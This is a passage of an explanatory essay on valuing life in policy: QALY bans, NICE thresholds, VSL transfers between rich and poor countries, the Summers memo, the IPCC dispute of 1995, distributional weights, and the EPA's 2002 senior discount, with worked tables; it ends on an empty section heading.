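The Affordable Care Act of 2010 bars a federal research institute from using a cost per QALY as its threshold for recommending care, and bars the health secretary from using such a threshold to decide what Medicare, the public insurance for older and disabled people, will cover (quoted in a letter to regulators from AAFA, a patients' group, 2023). The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, which let Medicare negotiate drug prices, forbids treating extra years of life as less valuable for patients who are elderly, disabled or terminally ill (Lakdawalla and Doctor, 2024, *A principled approach to non-discrimination in cost-effectiveness*).

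Managed Healthcare Executive reported that House Republicans passed a wider federal ban in February 2024. The bill did not become law, and two years later former members of Congress were still asking for a ban in *Congress should ban metric that devalues people with disabilities* (QOSHE, 2026).

HHS issued its own rule in May 2024 under Section 504, which bars bodies that receive federal money from discriminating against disabled people. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Value assessment methods* (2024) prohibits these bodies from denying or limiting care with any measure that "discounts the value of life extension on the basis of disability". The rule doesn't mention QALYs, and it still lets providers measure how much a treatment improves someone's life. It therefore addresses the heart drug example without treating cures as worthless.

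Seventeen states sued over the Section 504 rules in 2024. DREDF (2026), a disability rights organisation, reports that a court struck down the parts about community living on 23 September 2026, at the joint request of the remaining states and the federal government. The ban on discounting life extension still stands. The court left the states free to bring their other claims again. HHS still assigns a dollar value to a QALY in its own regulatory work, alongside a VSL of $14.1 million (Kearsley, 2026, *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026*).

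Britain still uses the QALY, and NICE has raised its threshold for new medicines from £20,000–£30,000 per QALY to £25,000–£35,000, the first formal increase since NICE began in 1999. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *NICE cost-effectiveness thresholds increased as UK strikes trade deal with United States* (2025) links the increase to the trade deal. For ultra-rare diseases, NICE can accept £100,000–£300,000 per QALY.

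NICE also multiplies the QALYs from treatments for severe conditions by 1.2 or 1.7. Suppose a drug costs £24,000 and adds one year of life at a score of 0.5. It costs £48,000 per QALY without a weight and about £28,200 with the weight of 1.7. The weight can therefore make up for a low score. But it depends on how many QALYs the treated condition takes away, so it does not give every disabled person's life equal value.

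### Giving every added year full credit

ICER introduced a different remedy in December 2018, as O’Day and Mezzio, in *Demystifying ICER’s Equal Value of Life Years Gained Metric*, recount. Its equal value life-year gives each added year the same credit whoever gets it, and counts improvements in quality only during the years a patient would have lived anyway. Anirban Basu and colleagues proposed health years in total, which also count improvements during the added years. Lakdawalla and Doctor set out formulas for both. In their versions, with the patient's untreated score held at 0.6, the measures compare like this:

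| What the drug does | QALYs | Equal value life-years | Health years in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds ten years for a person with a score of 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Adds ten years for a person who stays at 0.6 | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| Adds ten years for that person and cures the disability | 10 | 10 | 14 |
| Cures the disability for ten years the person would live anyway | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Equal value life-years remove the discount on the disabled person's survival and still give full credit for a cure that doesn't extend life. But they give no credit for the cure in the third row, because all ten years are added years, which count in full whether or not the person is cured. If one drug gave dying patients nine healthy years and another gave them ten years at a quality weight of 0.6, every patient might prefer the first, yet the second would score higher, by 10 to 9.

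The total can also depend on the order in which drugs arrive. Suppose one drug extends the patient's life by ten years and a second drug later cures the disability. The first counts for 10 equal value life-years and the second for 4. A single drug that did both would count for only 10, although the patient would be no worse off. The QALY total is 10 in either case. Lakdawalla and Doctor also find inconsistencies in the health-years-in-total measure. ICER reports the cost per QALY next to the cost per equal value life-year, so a buyer can at least see when the two differ.

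Lakdawalla and Doctor prefer a method called GRACE, which compares a patient's quality of life after treatment with what it was before the illness. Under certain assumptions about attitudes to risk, it counts a pneumonia patient's survival at full value if she has used a wheelchair since birth, because the treatment returns her to her usual state. It would still count the survival of Harris's accident victim at less than full value, because he could walk before the crash.

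## Lives in rich and poor countries, from 1991

A QALY counts the same whether the patient is rich or poor, but a VSL rises with income unless officials average it. Robinson, Hammitt and O'Keeffe (2019), in *Valuing Mortality Risk Reductions in Global Benefit-Cost Analysis*, calculate from official American figures that an average resident would pay nearly $1,000, about 1.7 percent of average income, to cut the risk of death by 1 in 10,000. In Malawi, average income in 2015 was $1,120, even after adjusting for lower prices there. Hardly anyone there could spend most of a year's income on such a small reduction in risk, however much they wanted to live.

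### Transferring a VSL between countries

Most poor countries have no good studies of their own, so analysts borrow a figure from a rich country A and adjust it to the income of a poor country B:

VSL(B) = VSL(A) × (income(B) ÷ income(A))ᵉ

The exponent *e* is the income elasticity of the VSL, roughly the percentage by which the VSL rises when income rises by 1 percent. If *e* is 1, the VSL is the same multiple of income everywhere. Robinson and colleagues start from an American VSL of $9.4 million and an average income of $57,900. Malawi's income is 1.9 percent of that, which gives these results:

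| Elasticity | VSL in Malawi | Payment for a 1-in-10,000 cut in risk | Malawian deaths that equal one American death |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | $881,000 | $88 (7.9% of income) | 11 |
| 1.0 | $182,000 | $18 (1.6% of income) | 52 |
| 1.5 | $25,300 | $2.53 (0.2% of income) | 372 |

The last column gives an exchange rate between lives, which here depends entirely on the choice of exponent. Researchers have since measured exchange rates of this kind between nationalities in language models.

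American agencies typically use elasticities of 0.4 to 0.6 to update their own VSL as incomes grow. Hammitt and Robinson (2011), in *The income elasticity of the value per statistical life*, thought such values looked "nonsensical" for much poorer populations. An elasticity of 0.6 implies that an average Malawian would spend almost a month's income to remove a 1-in-10,000 risk of death.

Robinson and colleagues prefer an elasticity of 1.5, with a floor of 20 times average income, but they had little evidence. They found 26 usable studies from 15 countries, none of which is now a low-income country. They set aside 12 of the 27 estimates as implausibly high or low, calculated the elasticity that would turn the American figure into each of the remaining 15, and got an average of 1.5. They rejected as too high the estimates in which people valued safety at a larger multiple of income than Americans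 do. This rules out any elasticity below 1, so the average partly reflects what the researchers considered plausible beforehand.

The estimate also depends on how income is measured. Malawi's average income was only $340 at market exchange rates, which don't adjust for its lower prices. Using that figure with an elasticity of 1 lowers the VSL from $182,000 to about $57,000.

### The World Bank memo

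In December 1991 Lawrence Summers, chief economist of the World Bank, signed a memo that applied such differences to pollution. The circulated version, *The Lawrence Summers Memo* (Summers, 1991), gives three reasons why the bank might encourage dirty industries to move to poor countries. The first is that the cost of unhealthy pollution depends on the earnings people lose through illness and death, so it is lowest where wages are lowest. The memo uses the human capital method here, and describes the logic of dumping toxic waste in the lowest-wage country as "impeccable". The second is that the first units of pollution do the least damage, and that thinly populated African countries are "vastly underpolluted". The third is that demand for a clean environment rises with income, so a pollutant that slightly raises the risk of prostate cancer will worry people less in a country where many children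 die before they are five.

Lant Pritchett, a young economist on Summers's staff, wrote the memo. He told Harvard Magazine's *Toxic Memo* (2001) that it was originally a seven-page critique of a draft bank report that claimed free trade would necessarily help the environment in developing countries. In an "ironic aside", he suggested that if dumping pollution on poor countries raised the world's welfare, the bank ought to endorse it. Someone then cut the memo to one page, removed the context and leaked it. Summers, who had signed the memo after a quick look, took the blame. In 1998 he called the basic sentiment "obviously all wrong".

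*The Economist* printed the passage under the title "Let them eat pollution". José Lutzenberger, Brazil's environment secretary, wrote to Summers that the reasoning was "perfectly logical but totally insane".

Even if Pritchett was joking, the argument needs an answer, because it follows from methods that economists use seriously. Suppose an incinerator will cause one death a year wherever it stands. Moving it from the United States to Malawi cuts the measured cost from $9.4 million to $182,000. If the owners offered the new neighbours $1 million a year, and the neighbours understood the risk and accepted, both sides would be better off in their own judgment. But the compensation test requires only that the owners could pay. If they don't, or if they pay the government or the landowner instead, the neighbours get the fumes and no compensation.

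According to Global Policy Forum, the memo ends by observing that people could use the moral objections to its argument just as well against every bank proposal for liberalisation. That is partly true, because freer trade also leaves losers whom nobody compensates. But a government can still retrain or pay a worker who loses his job, whereas it can do nothing for a neighbour whom the incinerator has killed.

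### The climate panel's dispute of 1995

Climate change raised the same problem on a larger scale, since rich countries had produced most of the emissions without asking anyone's permission. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, asked a group of economists led by David Pearce of University College London to review estimates of the damage. *Taking All Men Are Created Equal Seriously* recounts that their chapter valued a death at $1.5 million in rich countries, $300,000 in middle-income countries and $100,000 in poor ones. It put the damage from a doubling of carbon dioxide at 1.5 to 2 percent of the world's income.

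India's environment minister, Kamal Nath, wrote to ministers in other countries that the calculations were "absurd and discriminatory". The journalist Fred Pearce reported in *Global row over value of human life* (1995) that delegates from India, China, Brazil, Cuba and elsewhere then blocked a summary of the work at a meeting in Geneva in July. They wanted a single value for everyone, preferably the highest. The Independent reported that Sir Crispin Tickell, who advised the British prime minister on the environment, called the figures "ludicrous". Not all the authors were from rich countries, though. Down To Earth named R. K. Pachauri, of the Tata Energy Research Institute in India, as one of them.

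David Pearce refused to revise the chapter and called the dispute "scientific correctness versus political correctness". He conceded that a common value might be legitimate, but said the IPCC hadn't asked for one and that averaging the values would change little. Under the panel's rules, the summary had to reflect the chapter but also needed governments' approval.

They eventually approved a text that undercut the chapter without correcting it. The IPCC's *Summary for Policymakers* notes that there is "no consensus" on how to value statistical lives or add them up across countries, and describes what equal values would do. Some invented figures show the effect. Suppose warming kills 10,000 people in rich countries, 10,000 in middle-income countries and 80,000 in poor ones:

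| Value per death | Rich countries | Middle-income countries | Poor countries | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The chapter's three values | $15 billion | $3 billion | $8 billion | $26 billion |
| The average, $260,000, for all | $2.6 billion | $2.6 billion | $20.8 billion | $26 billion |
| $1.5 million for all | $15 billion | $15 billion | $120 billion | $150 billion |

Averaging doesn't change the total, as Pearce said, but it raises the poor countries' share from 31 to 80 percent. Using the rich countries' value for every life multiplies the total by almost six. Times Higher Education reported that, according to the summary, equal values would have reversed the authors' conclusion that preventing the damage would cost more than the damage. The approved section on damages mentions only an increase of "several times" in the total.

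Pearce told the same newspaper that valuing everyone equally would mean "allocating all our national income to life-saving". His objection was reasonable if every death was valued at $1.5 million. About 50 million people died each year in the mid-1990s, and valuing their deaths at that rate gives $75 trillion, more than twice the world's income. Nobody could have prevented most of those deaths at any price, but a government willing to pay up to $1.5 million to avert any death anywhere would soon run out of money. The objection is much weaker if every death is valued at an average figure.

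His claim about scientific correctness is harder to defend. Economists can measure what people in each country would pay, but adding those payments together without weighting them treats a dollar as equally important to everyone, which is as much an ethical choice as the one the delegates wanted.

Meyer and Cooper (1995), in *A Recalculation of the Social Costs of Climate Change*, pressed the objections for the Global Commons Institute, a British campaign group. They argued that people harmed by climate change are losing something, so the right measure is the compensation they would accept, and that rich countries' rates should apply because rich countries cause most of the damage. They valued every life at $1.5 million, changed many other assumptions, including the temperature and the value of land, and estimated the damage in 2050 at 12 to 130 percent of the world's income. Because they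 changed so much at once, the result can't show how much the value of life alone mattered.

Aubrey Meyer also pointed out that the economists valued lives as if poor countries would stay poor, even though the IPCC's emissions forecasts assumed that they would grow. If incomes grow 3 percent a year and VSL rises in proportion, a VSL of $100,000 in 1995 becomes about $500,000 by 2050.

The economists answered the critics by weighting the damages. *The Aggregation of Climate Change Damages* (Fankhauser, Tol and Pearce, 1997) worked through the welfare economics. Suppose each country's VSL is 100 times its average income, and analysts multiply each country's damages by the world's average income divided by that country's average income. The country's income cancels out, and every death counts as 100 times the world's average income. Using the same value for every death is therefore equivalent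 to using one particular set of income weights. The IPCC's *Working Group III* report of 2001 acknowledged that many analysts found different values unacceptable in a global policy, and cited an estimate of about 1 million euros for everyone.

### Who pays and who imposes the risk

Using the same value of a statistical life (VSL) for everyone can hurt the people it is meant to respect. Cass Sunstein, a law professor at Harvard, had argued for letting the VSL vary between people. His *Inequality and the Value of a Statistical Life* (2023) sets out both sides, including the objection that poor people shouldn't have to pay more for safety than they are willing to.

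Suppose Malawi's government considers a water rule that would cost each person $100 and cut each person's risk of death by 1 in 10,000. At the American VSL the benefit is $940 per person, so the rule passes. At a Malawian VSL of $182,000 the benefit is only $18. If Malawians pay for the rule themselves, rejecting it on the basis of the lower figure spares each of them a net loss of $82. The rule might even make them less safe, because some would otherwise have spent the money on food, a mosquito net or a trip to a clinic.

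If a foreign donor pays the $100, the people who drink the water gain something worth $18 to them at no cost, so their low VSL is no reason to refuse it. They would prefer $100 in cash, and a donor who can give either should take that preference seriously. But if the choice is between clean water and nothing, the rule helps them.

The argument for a low value fails when somebody else creates the danger. If a foreign company's factory adds 1 in 10,000 to the neighbours' risk of death, $18 is what each of them could spare to make it stop. That doesn't entitle the company to poison them whenever stopping would cost more than $18 a head. Meyer and Cooper thought the solution was to ask how much compensation people would accept, since incomes don't limit the answer. This may not work, because for tiny risks the amount people would accept should be nearly the same as the amount they would pay,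 and a very poor person might accept $20. The stronger objection to emissions is that nobody asked the victims whether they would accept the risk, or paid them even $20.

So a poor country has good reason to use its own VSL when it evaluates its own road and water projects, but rich countries have no good reason to use that VSL to value the deaths their emissions cause there.

Within one country, who pays for protection usually depends on the regulation. A water company passes the cost of cleaner water on to the people who drink it, while customers and shareholders across a region pay for a power station's filters. Legal Planet's *Should We Use Regulation to Reduce Inequality* (2023) defends one VSL for all, arguing that society owes equal resources to protecting each member's life. That argument is persuasive for the power station's filters, but applying a uniform value to drinking water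 may make poor households buy protection they can't afford.

The Center for Progressive Reform's *The Backdoor Discrimination of Cost-Benefit Analysis* objects that if the value assigned to a life varied with income, rules on toxins in caviar would be stricter than rules protecting the poor. But if caviar eaters bear the whole cost of the stricter rules, nobody else loses. The objection is stronger when the government has a fixed number of inspectors, because those checking caviar can't check anything else.

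### Distributional weights

Distributional weights can build the question of who pays into the calculation. In 2023 OMB, the White House budget office, offered agencies this formula:

weight = (median income ÷ group's income)^1.4

The exponent describes how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. A household on half the median income gets a weight of 2.64, and one on twice the median gets 0.38.

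Suppose a rule costs $100 and brings one person safety worth $100 at a uniform VSL. Without weights, the rule breaks even whoever pays. Weighting the cost changes that:

| Who pays the $100 | Weighted cost | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| A household on half the median income | $264 | −$164 |
| A household on the median income | $100 | $0 |
| A household on twice the median income | $38 | +$62 |

The table leaves the $100 benefit the same for everyone, which is correct only if the VSL rises with income as fast as the weight falls. The weighted value of a life is proportional to income raised to the power *e* − 1.4, where *e* is the income elasticity of the VSL. If *e* is 1.4, income cancels out and all lives count equally. If *e* is 0.6, saving someone on half the median income counts three times as much as saving someone on twice the median.

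OMB assumed that the two effects cancel. *Why Office of Management and Budget's (OMB) Social Welfare Function Is Not Society's Social Welfare Function* argues that the evidence doesn't support this assumption, and that weights based on the measured elasticity would protect people unequally. It also argues that weighting property losses could be wasteful. With a weight of 2.64, an agency could justify spending $250 of a median household's money to prevent $100 of flood damage to a poorer household, even though giving the poorer household $100 would cost less.

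The formula came in a revision of Circular A-4, OMB's instructions for cost-benefit analysis, which had been in force since 2003. *Improving Distributional Analysis in Regulatory Evaluation* (2025) explains that the new version made weights an option. OMB had sent its draft to outside reviewers, and most of them thought the changes on distribution were unwise, according to *What OIRA Peer Reviewers Advised Regarding Notable Proposed Updates to Circular A-4* (2025). OMB issued the final version on 9 November 2023, and *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* records that it applied to proposed rules from March 2024.

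President Trump ordered OMB to revoke the revised Circular A-4 less than a year later, on 31 January 2025, and bring back the 2003 version. Cordes (2026), in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*, therefore dates the change to January, while others date it to February. Viscusi thinks that any Republican administration would have revoked the revised circular, and that a centrist Democratic one would probably have done the same because of the weights. The 2003 version calls for agencies to describe separately who gains and who loses, and has no formula for weighting them.

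The UK Treasury's *Green Book*, its guide to appraising public spending, has long allowed weights with an exponent of 1.3, which gives a household on half the median income a weight of about 2.5. It also tells analysts to show the unweighted result, so that readers can see how much the case for a project depends on the weights. British departments have seldom used them.

### Asking people in Ghana and Kenya

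All the figures for poor countries so far came from formulas that people elsewhere had devised. GiveWell, an American organisation that recommends charities, had also relied on its own staff's judgments to compare charities that prevent deaths with charities that hand out cash. It commissioned a survey from the research organisation IDinsight. IDinsight's *Measuring People's Preferences as a Case Study in Shifting Power* describes the survey, which interviewed 1,820 low-income people in Ghana and Kenya in 2018 and 2019. Interviewers asked what people would pay to reduce their own risk of death, and how they would trade lives saved in a community against higher incomes.

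*Using People's Preferences and Values to Inform Funding Decisions* (Stein and Li, 2021) reports that respondents put more weight on saving lives, relative to cash, than GiveWell had assumed. A summary of IDinsight's *Save a life or receive cash?* (2019) gives a VSL of $38,000 to $115,000, higher than extrapolation from rich countries had predicted. At the average Malawian income in the first table, that range would correspond to elasticities of about 1.1 to 1.4.

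The recipients' VSL helps a donor choose between averting deaths and giving cash. It doesn't limit how much anyone should spend on saving the recipients, because here the donors pay. Suppose $5,000 would either avert one death or go to the same community as cash. At a VSL of $38,000, people there would value the averted death at more than seven times the cash. Even at the $25,300 that the formula gives with an elasticity of 1.5, they would value it at about five times the cash. The survey therefore matters most for programmes that avert deaths at a much higher cost, where the two gifts are close in value to the recipients.

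GiveWell doubts that the answers represent a true and credible set of preferences, but it still uses them. According to its *IDinsight — Updated Beneficiary Preference Research and Pilots (2025)*, GiveWell's current weights are based partly on the 2019 survey, and it is paying for trials of newer methods. Its earlier weights had favoured people over five, but the respondents consistently put a higher value on saving young children than on saving older children or adults.

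## The lower value put on older lives, 2002 to the present

American agencies use the same VSL for rich and poor people, but in 2002 the EPA tried a lower one for older people. It was estimating the benefits of Clear Skies, President Bush's proposal to cut power stations' emissions of sulphur dioxide, nitrogen oxides and mercury by about 70 percent. About three-quarters of the people whose deaths the plan would prevent were over 65, so the estimate depended heavily on the value the agency gave to older lives.

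EPA's *Technical Addendum* (2002) gives two estimates of the health benefits in 2020. The base estimate of $93 billion uses a VSL of $6.1 million for everyone. The alternative estimate of $11 billion starts from $3.7 million and cuts it by 37 percent, to $2.3 million, for people over 70. (The tables put the cutoff at 65.) Opponents called this the "senior death discount", and some accounts blamed it for the whole gap of $82 billion. But the alternative estimate differed in four other ways too. Making the changes one at a time gives roughly these results:

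| Change to the base estimate | Benefits removed |
|---|---|
| Count only deaths soon after exposure (7,200, not 11,900) | $35 billion |
| Take the VSL from five surveys, leaving out wage studies | $20 billion |
| Cut the VSL of older people by 37 percent | $10 billion |
| Count only the years of life each person would lose | $15 billion |
| Value chronic bronchitis by the costs of the illness | $2 billion |

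(The second row also removes a delay between exposure and death that the base estimate had allowed for.)

In this order, the discount explains about 12 percent of the gap. If it came last, it would remove only about $5 billion, because the other changes would have left little to cut. If it came first, it would remove about $25 billion, or 30 percent of the gap.

The alternative estimate ended up valuing most older victims more highly than younger ones. The EPA spread $2.3 million over the ten years that an older person might have left, and $3.7 million over 35 years for a younger one. After discounting, each year was worth $258,000 for the older person and $163,000 for the younger. The agency then assumed that most victims would have lived only five more years whatever their age, since many already had serious heart disease. Preventing a death in 2020 was therefore valued at $1.6 million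 if the person was over 65 and $1.0 million if not. Under this assumption, the decades that a healthy 30-year-old could have lived after the fifth year counted for nothing. A British score for allocating livers later treated younger patients in much the same way.

Clear Skies would have cost $6.5 billion in 2020, so its benefits exceeded its costs on either estimate. The choice of estimate mattered more for deciding how strict the limits should be, because a tighter limit could easily pass a cost-benefit test with benefits near $93 billion and fail it with benefits near $11 billion.

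### The survey behind the 37 percent

The discount came from the British coach-trip survey of 1982. In a 1989 analysis, Michael Jones-Lee found that a 70-year-old would pay 63 percent as much as a 40-year-old for the same cut in risk. In a second survey, in 1993, the figure was 92 percent. The EPA wrote that it had picked the lower figure to show the largest effect age could have. When it applied each survey's full set of age adjustments to the base estimate, total benefits fell by 41 percent using the 1982 survey and by 8 percent using the 1993 survey.

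Other surveys did little to support a cut of 37 percent at 65. In the Ontario survey by Alan Krupnick and colleagues, offers fell by about a third, but only after 70. The Center for Effective Government's *Graham Advises Agencies on Valuing Lives of Seniors* (2003) reports that an American survey of 2002 found no meaningful variation with age, and that Jones-Lee had told a newspaper, "I certainly wouldn't argue for my 1982 figure". *A Tale of the Tails* (Kniesner and Viscusi, 2024) describes a later American survey about asthma treatments. That survey put the VSL at $6 million to $10 million from age 23 to 75, $4.9 million at 85 and $2.3 million at 92.

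These surveys suggest that the VSL falls late in life, perhaps not until well after 65, but they can't establish by how much. The amounts people offered to pay in the Ontario survey rose far too little with the size of the risk cut, so a difference of a third between age groups could easily come from differences in how the groups understood the question.

### Stickers at UCLA

In April 2003 the EPA held a hearing at the University of California, Los Angeles, to ask older people how it could better protect them from pollution. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Placing Lower Value on Senior Lives Stirs Anger*, some wore stickers reading "Senior Discount, 37% Off". A 67-year-old activist brought his 87-year-old mother in her wheelchair and asked what family would put a price on a grandparent's life.

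John Graham, who ran the White House office that reviews regulations, answered by email that recent analyses had valued a year of life at $273,000 for older people and $172,000 for everyone else. This was true, but the higher figure came mostly from dividing by ten years instead of 35, not from evidence that older people valued each year more.

The EPA's administrator, Christine Todd Whitman, gave way on 7 May and said, "The senior discount factor has been stopped." *Administration Policy Shows No Respect For Seniors* (2003), from the Senate Governmental Affairs Committee, reproduces a letter in which Senator Joseph Lieberman recalled her words. Graham at first insisted that the overall approach was valid, but on 30 May he sent agencies a memo telling them to stop using the factor and to apply the same VSL at every age. If they also counted life-years, they were to show the results of both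 methods and use a higher value per year for older people.

The Center for Effective Government objected that a higher value per year for older people wouldn't solve the problem. They would still count for less unless the higher value fully offset their shorter life expectancy, and if it did, there would be no point in counting years.

The large gap between the estimates remained after Whitman's announcement. In July, the EPA's new base estimate was $110 billion and its new alternative estimate was $21 billion, according to NACAA (2003), which represents air pollution agencies. Congress never passed the bill.

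Other governments had made similar adjustments. In 2000, when Canada was considering new rules on tobacco packaging, it used a VSL 25 percent lower for people over 65. Resources for the Future, an American research organisation, reports that in 2001 the European Commission recommended a VSL that declines with age, and that it later switched to counting life-years.

### How the VSL changes over a lifetime

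A 20-year-old has more years to lose than a 60-year-old, so the younger person would seem likely to pay more for safety. Economic theory supports this if people can borrow freely against future earnings and buy annuities, which pay an income until death. They can then spend the same amount every year, and the VSL falls steadily from birth.

Real 20-year-olds can't borrow that freely. They have a lot to lose by dying but little money now, so each dollar they give up reduces their well-being more. Donald Shepard and Richard Zeckhauser modelled people who could save but not borrow or buy annuities, which they called the Robinson Crusoe case. In this model, the VSL rose through early adulthood, peaked at about 40 and then fell.

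The first wage studies mostly found that the VSL falls with age, but many assumed a linear relationship. Aldy and Viscusi point out in *Age Differences in the Value of Statistical Life* that this assumption produced absurd results for older workers. In Thaler and Rosen's data, the VSL was $1.9 million at 25, $0.2 million at 40 and minus $1.4 million at 55. A negative VSL would mean that the older men gave up pay to take more dangerous jobs.

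The studies also used the same risk of death for every worker in an industry or occupation. Older workers have fewer accidents but are more likely to die from them, so a 60-year-old in manufacturing is 80 percent more likely to die at work than a 30-year-old. When Aldy and Viscusi used separate death rates for each age group, the VSL rose and then fell with age. It peaked between ages 35 and 44 in six of the eight years they studied, and between 25 and 34 in the other two.

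Comparing people of different ages in the same year mixes the effect of age with that of generation, because workers born in 1970 could expect to earn more over their lives than those born in 1940. After correcting for year of birth, Aldy and Viscusi found that the VSL peaked later and declined more slowly. In 2022 dollars, it was $6.1 million at 18, $14.3 million at 46 and $9.4 million at 62.

Some studies find little or no fall in the VSL at older ages. Kniesner, Viscusi and Ziliak (2006) accounted for how much people spend and found that the VSL stays almost flat after a peak in the early fifties. V. Kerry Smith and colleagues (2004) found that it was highest for workers in their early sixties, though their method also gave large negative values for younger workers, which casts doubt on their other results. The rise in early adulthood is better established than the size of the later fall.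 All these studies stop at about age 65, and most deaths from air pollution occur after that age.

### One value for every year

The value of a statistical life-year (VSLY) is a VSL spread evenly over the person's remaining years. With a discount rate of *r* and *L* years left,

VSLY = r × VSL ÷ (1 − (1 + r)⁻ᴸ)

Take the 62-year-old with a VSL of $9.4 million and about 21 years left. At a discount rate of 3 percent, the 21 years count as 15.4, so each is worth $610,000. The same sum for the other two ages, with rounded life expectancies, gives very different values per year:

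| Age | Years left | VSL from wages | Value per year | VSL if every year were worth $516,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 60 | $6.1 million | $220,000 | $14.3 million |
| 46 | 34 | $14.3 million | $677,000 | $10.9 million |
| 62 | 21 | $9.4 million | $610,000 | $8.0 million |

The $516,000 is the average VSLY that Kniesner and Viscusi report. Applying it to everybody more than doubles the 18-year-old's VSL and ranks the three people in the wrong order. Dividing a VSL by the years left gives a value per year, but that value need not be the same for people of other ages. An analyst who uses a constant value is either making a moral choice to count years equally or assuming that the value is the same at every age, which the wage data contradict.

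The choice of method matters a good deal when most of the people at risk are old. Aldy and Viscusi valued the deaths that a later EPA analysis expected Clear Skies to avert in 2010, using four methods:

| Method | 1,900 deaths under 65 | 6,000 deaths at 65 and over |
|---|---|---|
| One VSL of $6.3 million | $12.0 billion | $37.8 billion |
| The 37 percent discount | $12.0 billion | $23.8 billion |
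| VSLs by age, from wages | $11.9 billion | $22.9 billion |
| About $275,000 per life-year | $11.5 billion | $15.9 billion |

The wage data gave almost the same answer as the discount that Whitman had dropped, but they are weak support for using it in policy. Aldy and Viscusi had to apply the VSL of workers aged 58 to 62 to everyone older. And when they gave each worker the industry's average risk, without adjusting for age, the value of the older deaths rose to $36.0 billion and the discount nearly disappeared. They think the age-specific risks are more accurate, but using the industry average is also common.

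Counting life-years would also change which kinds of regulation look worthwhile. Viscusi, Jahn Hakes and Alan Carlin (1997) compared the years lost to different causes of death with those lost in car crashes. By this measure, the cost of saving a life more than doubled for environmental rules but hardly changed for workplace and transport rules.

### Years left and years already lived

Cass Sunstein argued in 2004 that government should count life-years anyway, because saving a young person usually produces more welfare than saving an old one. He didn't think this discriminated against the old in the way a lower value for one race would. Every old person was once young, so a rule that favours the young can benefit everyone over a lifetime. He considered an equal VSL more suspect, because it gives each of an older person's remaining years more weight than each of a younger person's.

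Sunstein's argument works best for a rule that has been in force for a lifetime. People who were 75 in 2003 had not received extra protection in their youth in exchange for the discount.

In 1997 the economist Alan Williams defended a different reason to favour the young, known as the "fair innings" argument. According to this argument, everyone is entitled to a normal span of life, perhaps 70 years, so dying earlier is unfair and any years beyond it are a bonus. Williams measured the span in quality-adjusted life years and wanted to give more weight to health gains for people who would otherwise fall short of it.

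Counting life-years measures only how much longer people could live, whereas the fair innings argument also takes into account how long they have already lived. Suppose a single dose of a drug could give either five more years to a 30-year-old or ten more to a 60-year-old. Counting life-years favours the 60-year-old, but the fair innings argument favours the 30-year-old, who would die at 35 even with the drug. Williams recognised that the fair innings argument would also, awkwardly, give women lower priority than men because women live longer.

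John Harris, the critic of QALYs, had described the fair innings argument in 1985 and found it tempting, but he replied that everyone who wants to go on living stands to lose the same thing, the rest of their life. A woman of 75 doesn't know how long she has left, and she may value the rest of her life as much as she did at 30. This is a persuasive objection to telling her that her life is worth less, but it is less persuasive as a rule for choosing whom to save, because most people think dying at 20 is a greater misfortune than dying at 90, and many 90-year-olds would agree.

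Robert Hahn and Scott Wallsten, of the American Enterprise Institute, defended the senior discount with a hypothetical case. A fire chief has one pump and can save either 11 people in a nursing home or 10 toddlers in a nursery. They thought the chief should obviously choose the toddlers. The Center for Effective Government answered that a real town would have enough pumps. That reply avoids the question of whom to save when there isn't enough for everyone, which hospitals do face, since they have sometimes run short of ventilators and are always short of organs.

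But a power station's filters, unlike the pump, don't force a choice between the nursing home and the nursery, because they clean the air for both. Putting a lower value on older lives would have let power companies avoid some of the cost of protecting older people, without moving that money to the young. Even someone who would save the toddlers can therefore reject the discount for Clear Skies.

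The Federalist Society's *The Benefits and Costs of Sound Economics* criticizes the protesters for confusing economic value with moral value. They did sometimes treat the $2.3 million as a judgment of what a grandparent was worth. But the figure would also have affected how much protection older people got, and the protesters had good reason to object to that.

### Age weights in the burden of disease

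Researchers measuring the world's health problems also gave some ages more weight than others. In the 1990s, the Global Burden of Disease project began counting disability-adjusted life years (DALYs), which are years of healthy life lost to illness or early death. It multiplied each year by a weight:

weight = 0.1658 × age × e^(−0.04 × age)

The weight was zero at birth and 0.68 at age 5, peaked at 1.52 at age 25 and fell to 0.71 at age 70. A year lost at 25 counted more than twice as much as a year lost at 70. Christopher Murray, who developed the measure, argued that children and old people depend on young adults, so illness at 25 harms others as well. He also said that everyone passes through every age.

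Critics saw the weights as a return to the human capital method, because they favoured the years in which people work and raise families. Counting the benefit to dependants also makes it unclear what the total measures, since a childless 25-year-old gets the same weight as a parent of three. The project dropped the weights from the estimates it published in 2012, so a healthy year now counts the same at any age.

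### The return of age-based values

Kniesner and Viscusi report that the senior discount reappeared in 2022 in the EPA's work on the damage from greenhouse gases. They say the method divides a VSL of $12.6 million by 38.6 years, the remaining life expectancy at about age 40, and multiplies the result, $326,000 a year, by the years each victim has left. This gives a VSL of $18.6 million at age 20, $7.2 million at 60 and $4.8 million at 70.

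That is a cut of 62 percent at 70, much deeper than the one that brought protesters to UCLA. It seems to have caused no comparable outcry, perhaps because few people who see a price per tonne of carbon dioxide can tell what ages were used to calculate it. Kniesner and Viscusi object that the method doesn't discount later years, which lowers the value given to each year, and that it leaves out the evidence that older workers value a year more highly than young ones do. They would use one average VSL for all ages in most cases and count life-years only when the gain in life is very short.

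Aldy and Viscusi guessed in 2007 that few people would have complained if the EPA had raised the value of children's lives instead of lowering that of older people's. In 2023 the Consumer Product Safety Commission proposed valuing a child's life at $23.2 million and an adult's at $11.6 million. It had already used a doubled value for children in its analysis of a rule on window-blind cords, which can strangle small children. The rule's costs still exceeded its benefits, but the commission adopted it, as the law allowed. Kniesner and Viscusi call the evidence for doubling the value mixed, because some surveys find that parents would pay about twice as much to protect a child as themselves and others find no difference. They also point out that if an 18-year-old's VSL is what the wage data suggest, the doubled value would drop by 75 percent on a child's eighteenth birthday.

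The greenhouse gas estimates lost most of their influence in 2025 for reasons unrelated to age. In January President Trump told the EPA to consider eliminating the social cost of carbon from federal decisions, and in May the White House told agencies to stop putting a dollar value on greenhouse gas emissions unless a law required it. Under the restored 2003 version of Circular A-4, agencies that count life-years should still use a larger value per year for older people.

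## Whether to price life at all, and the EPA's decision of 2026

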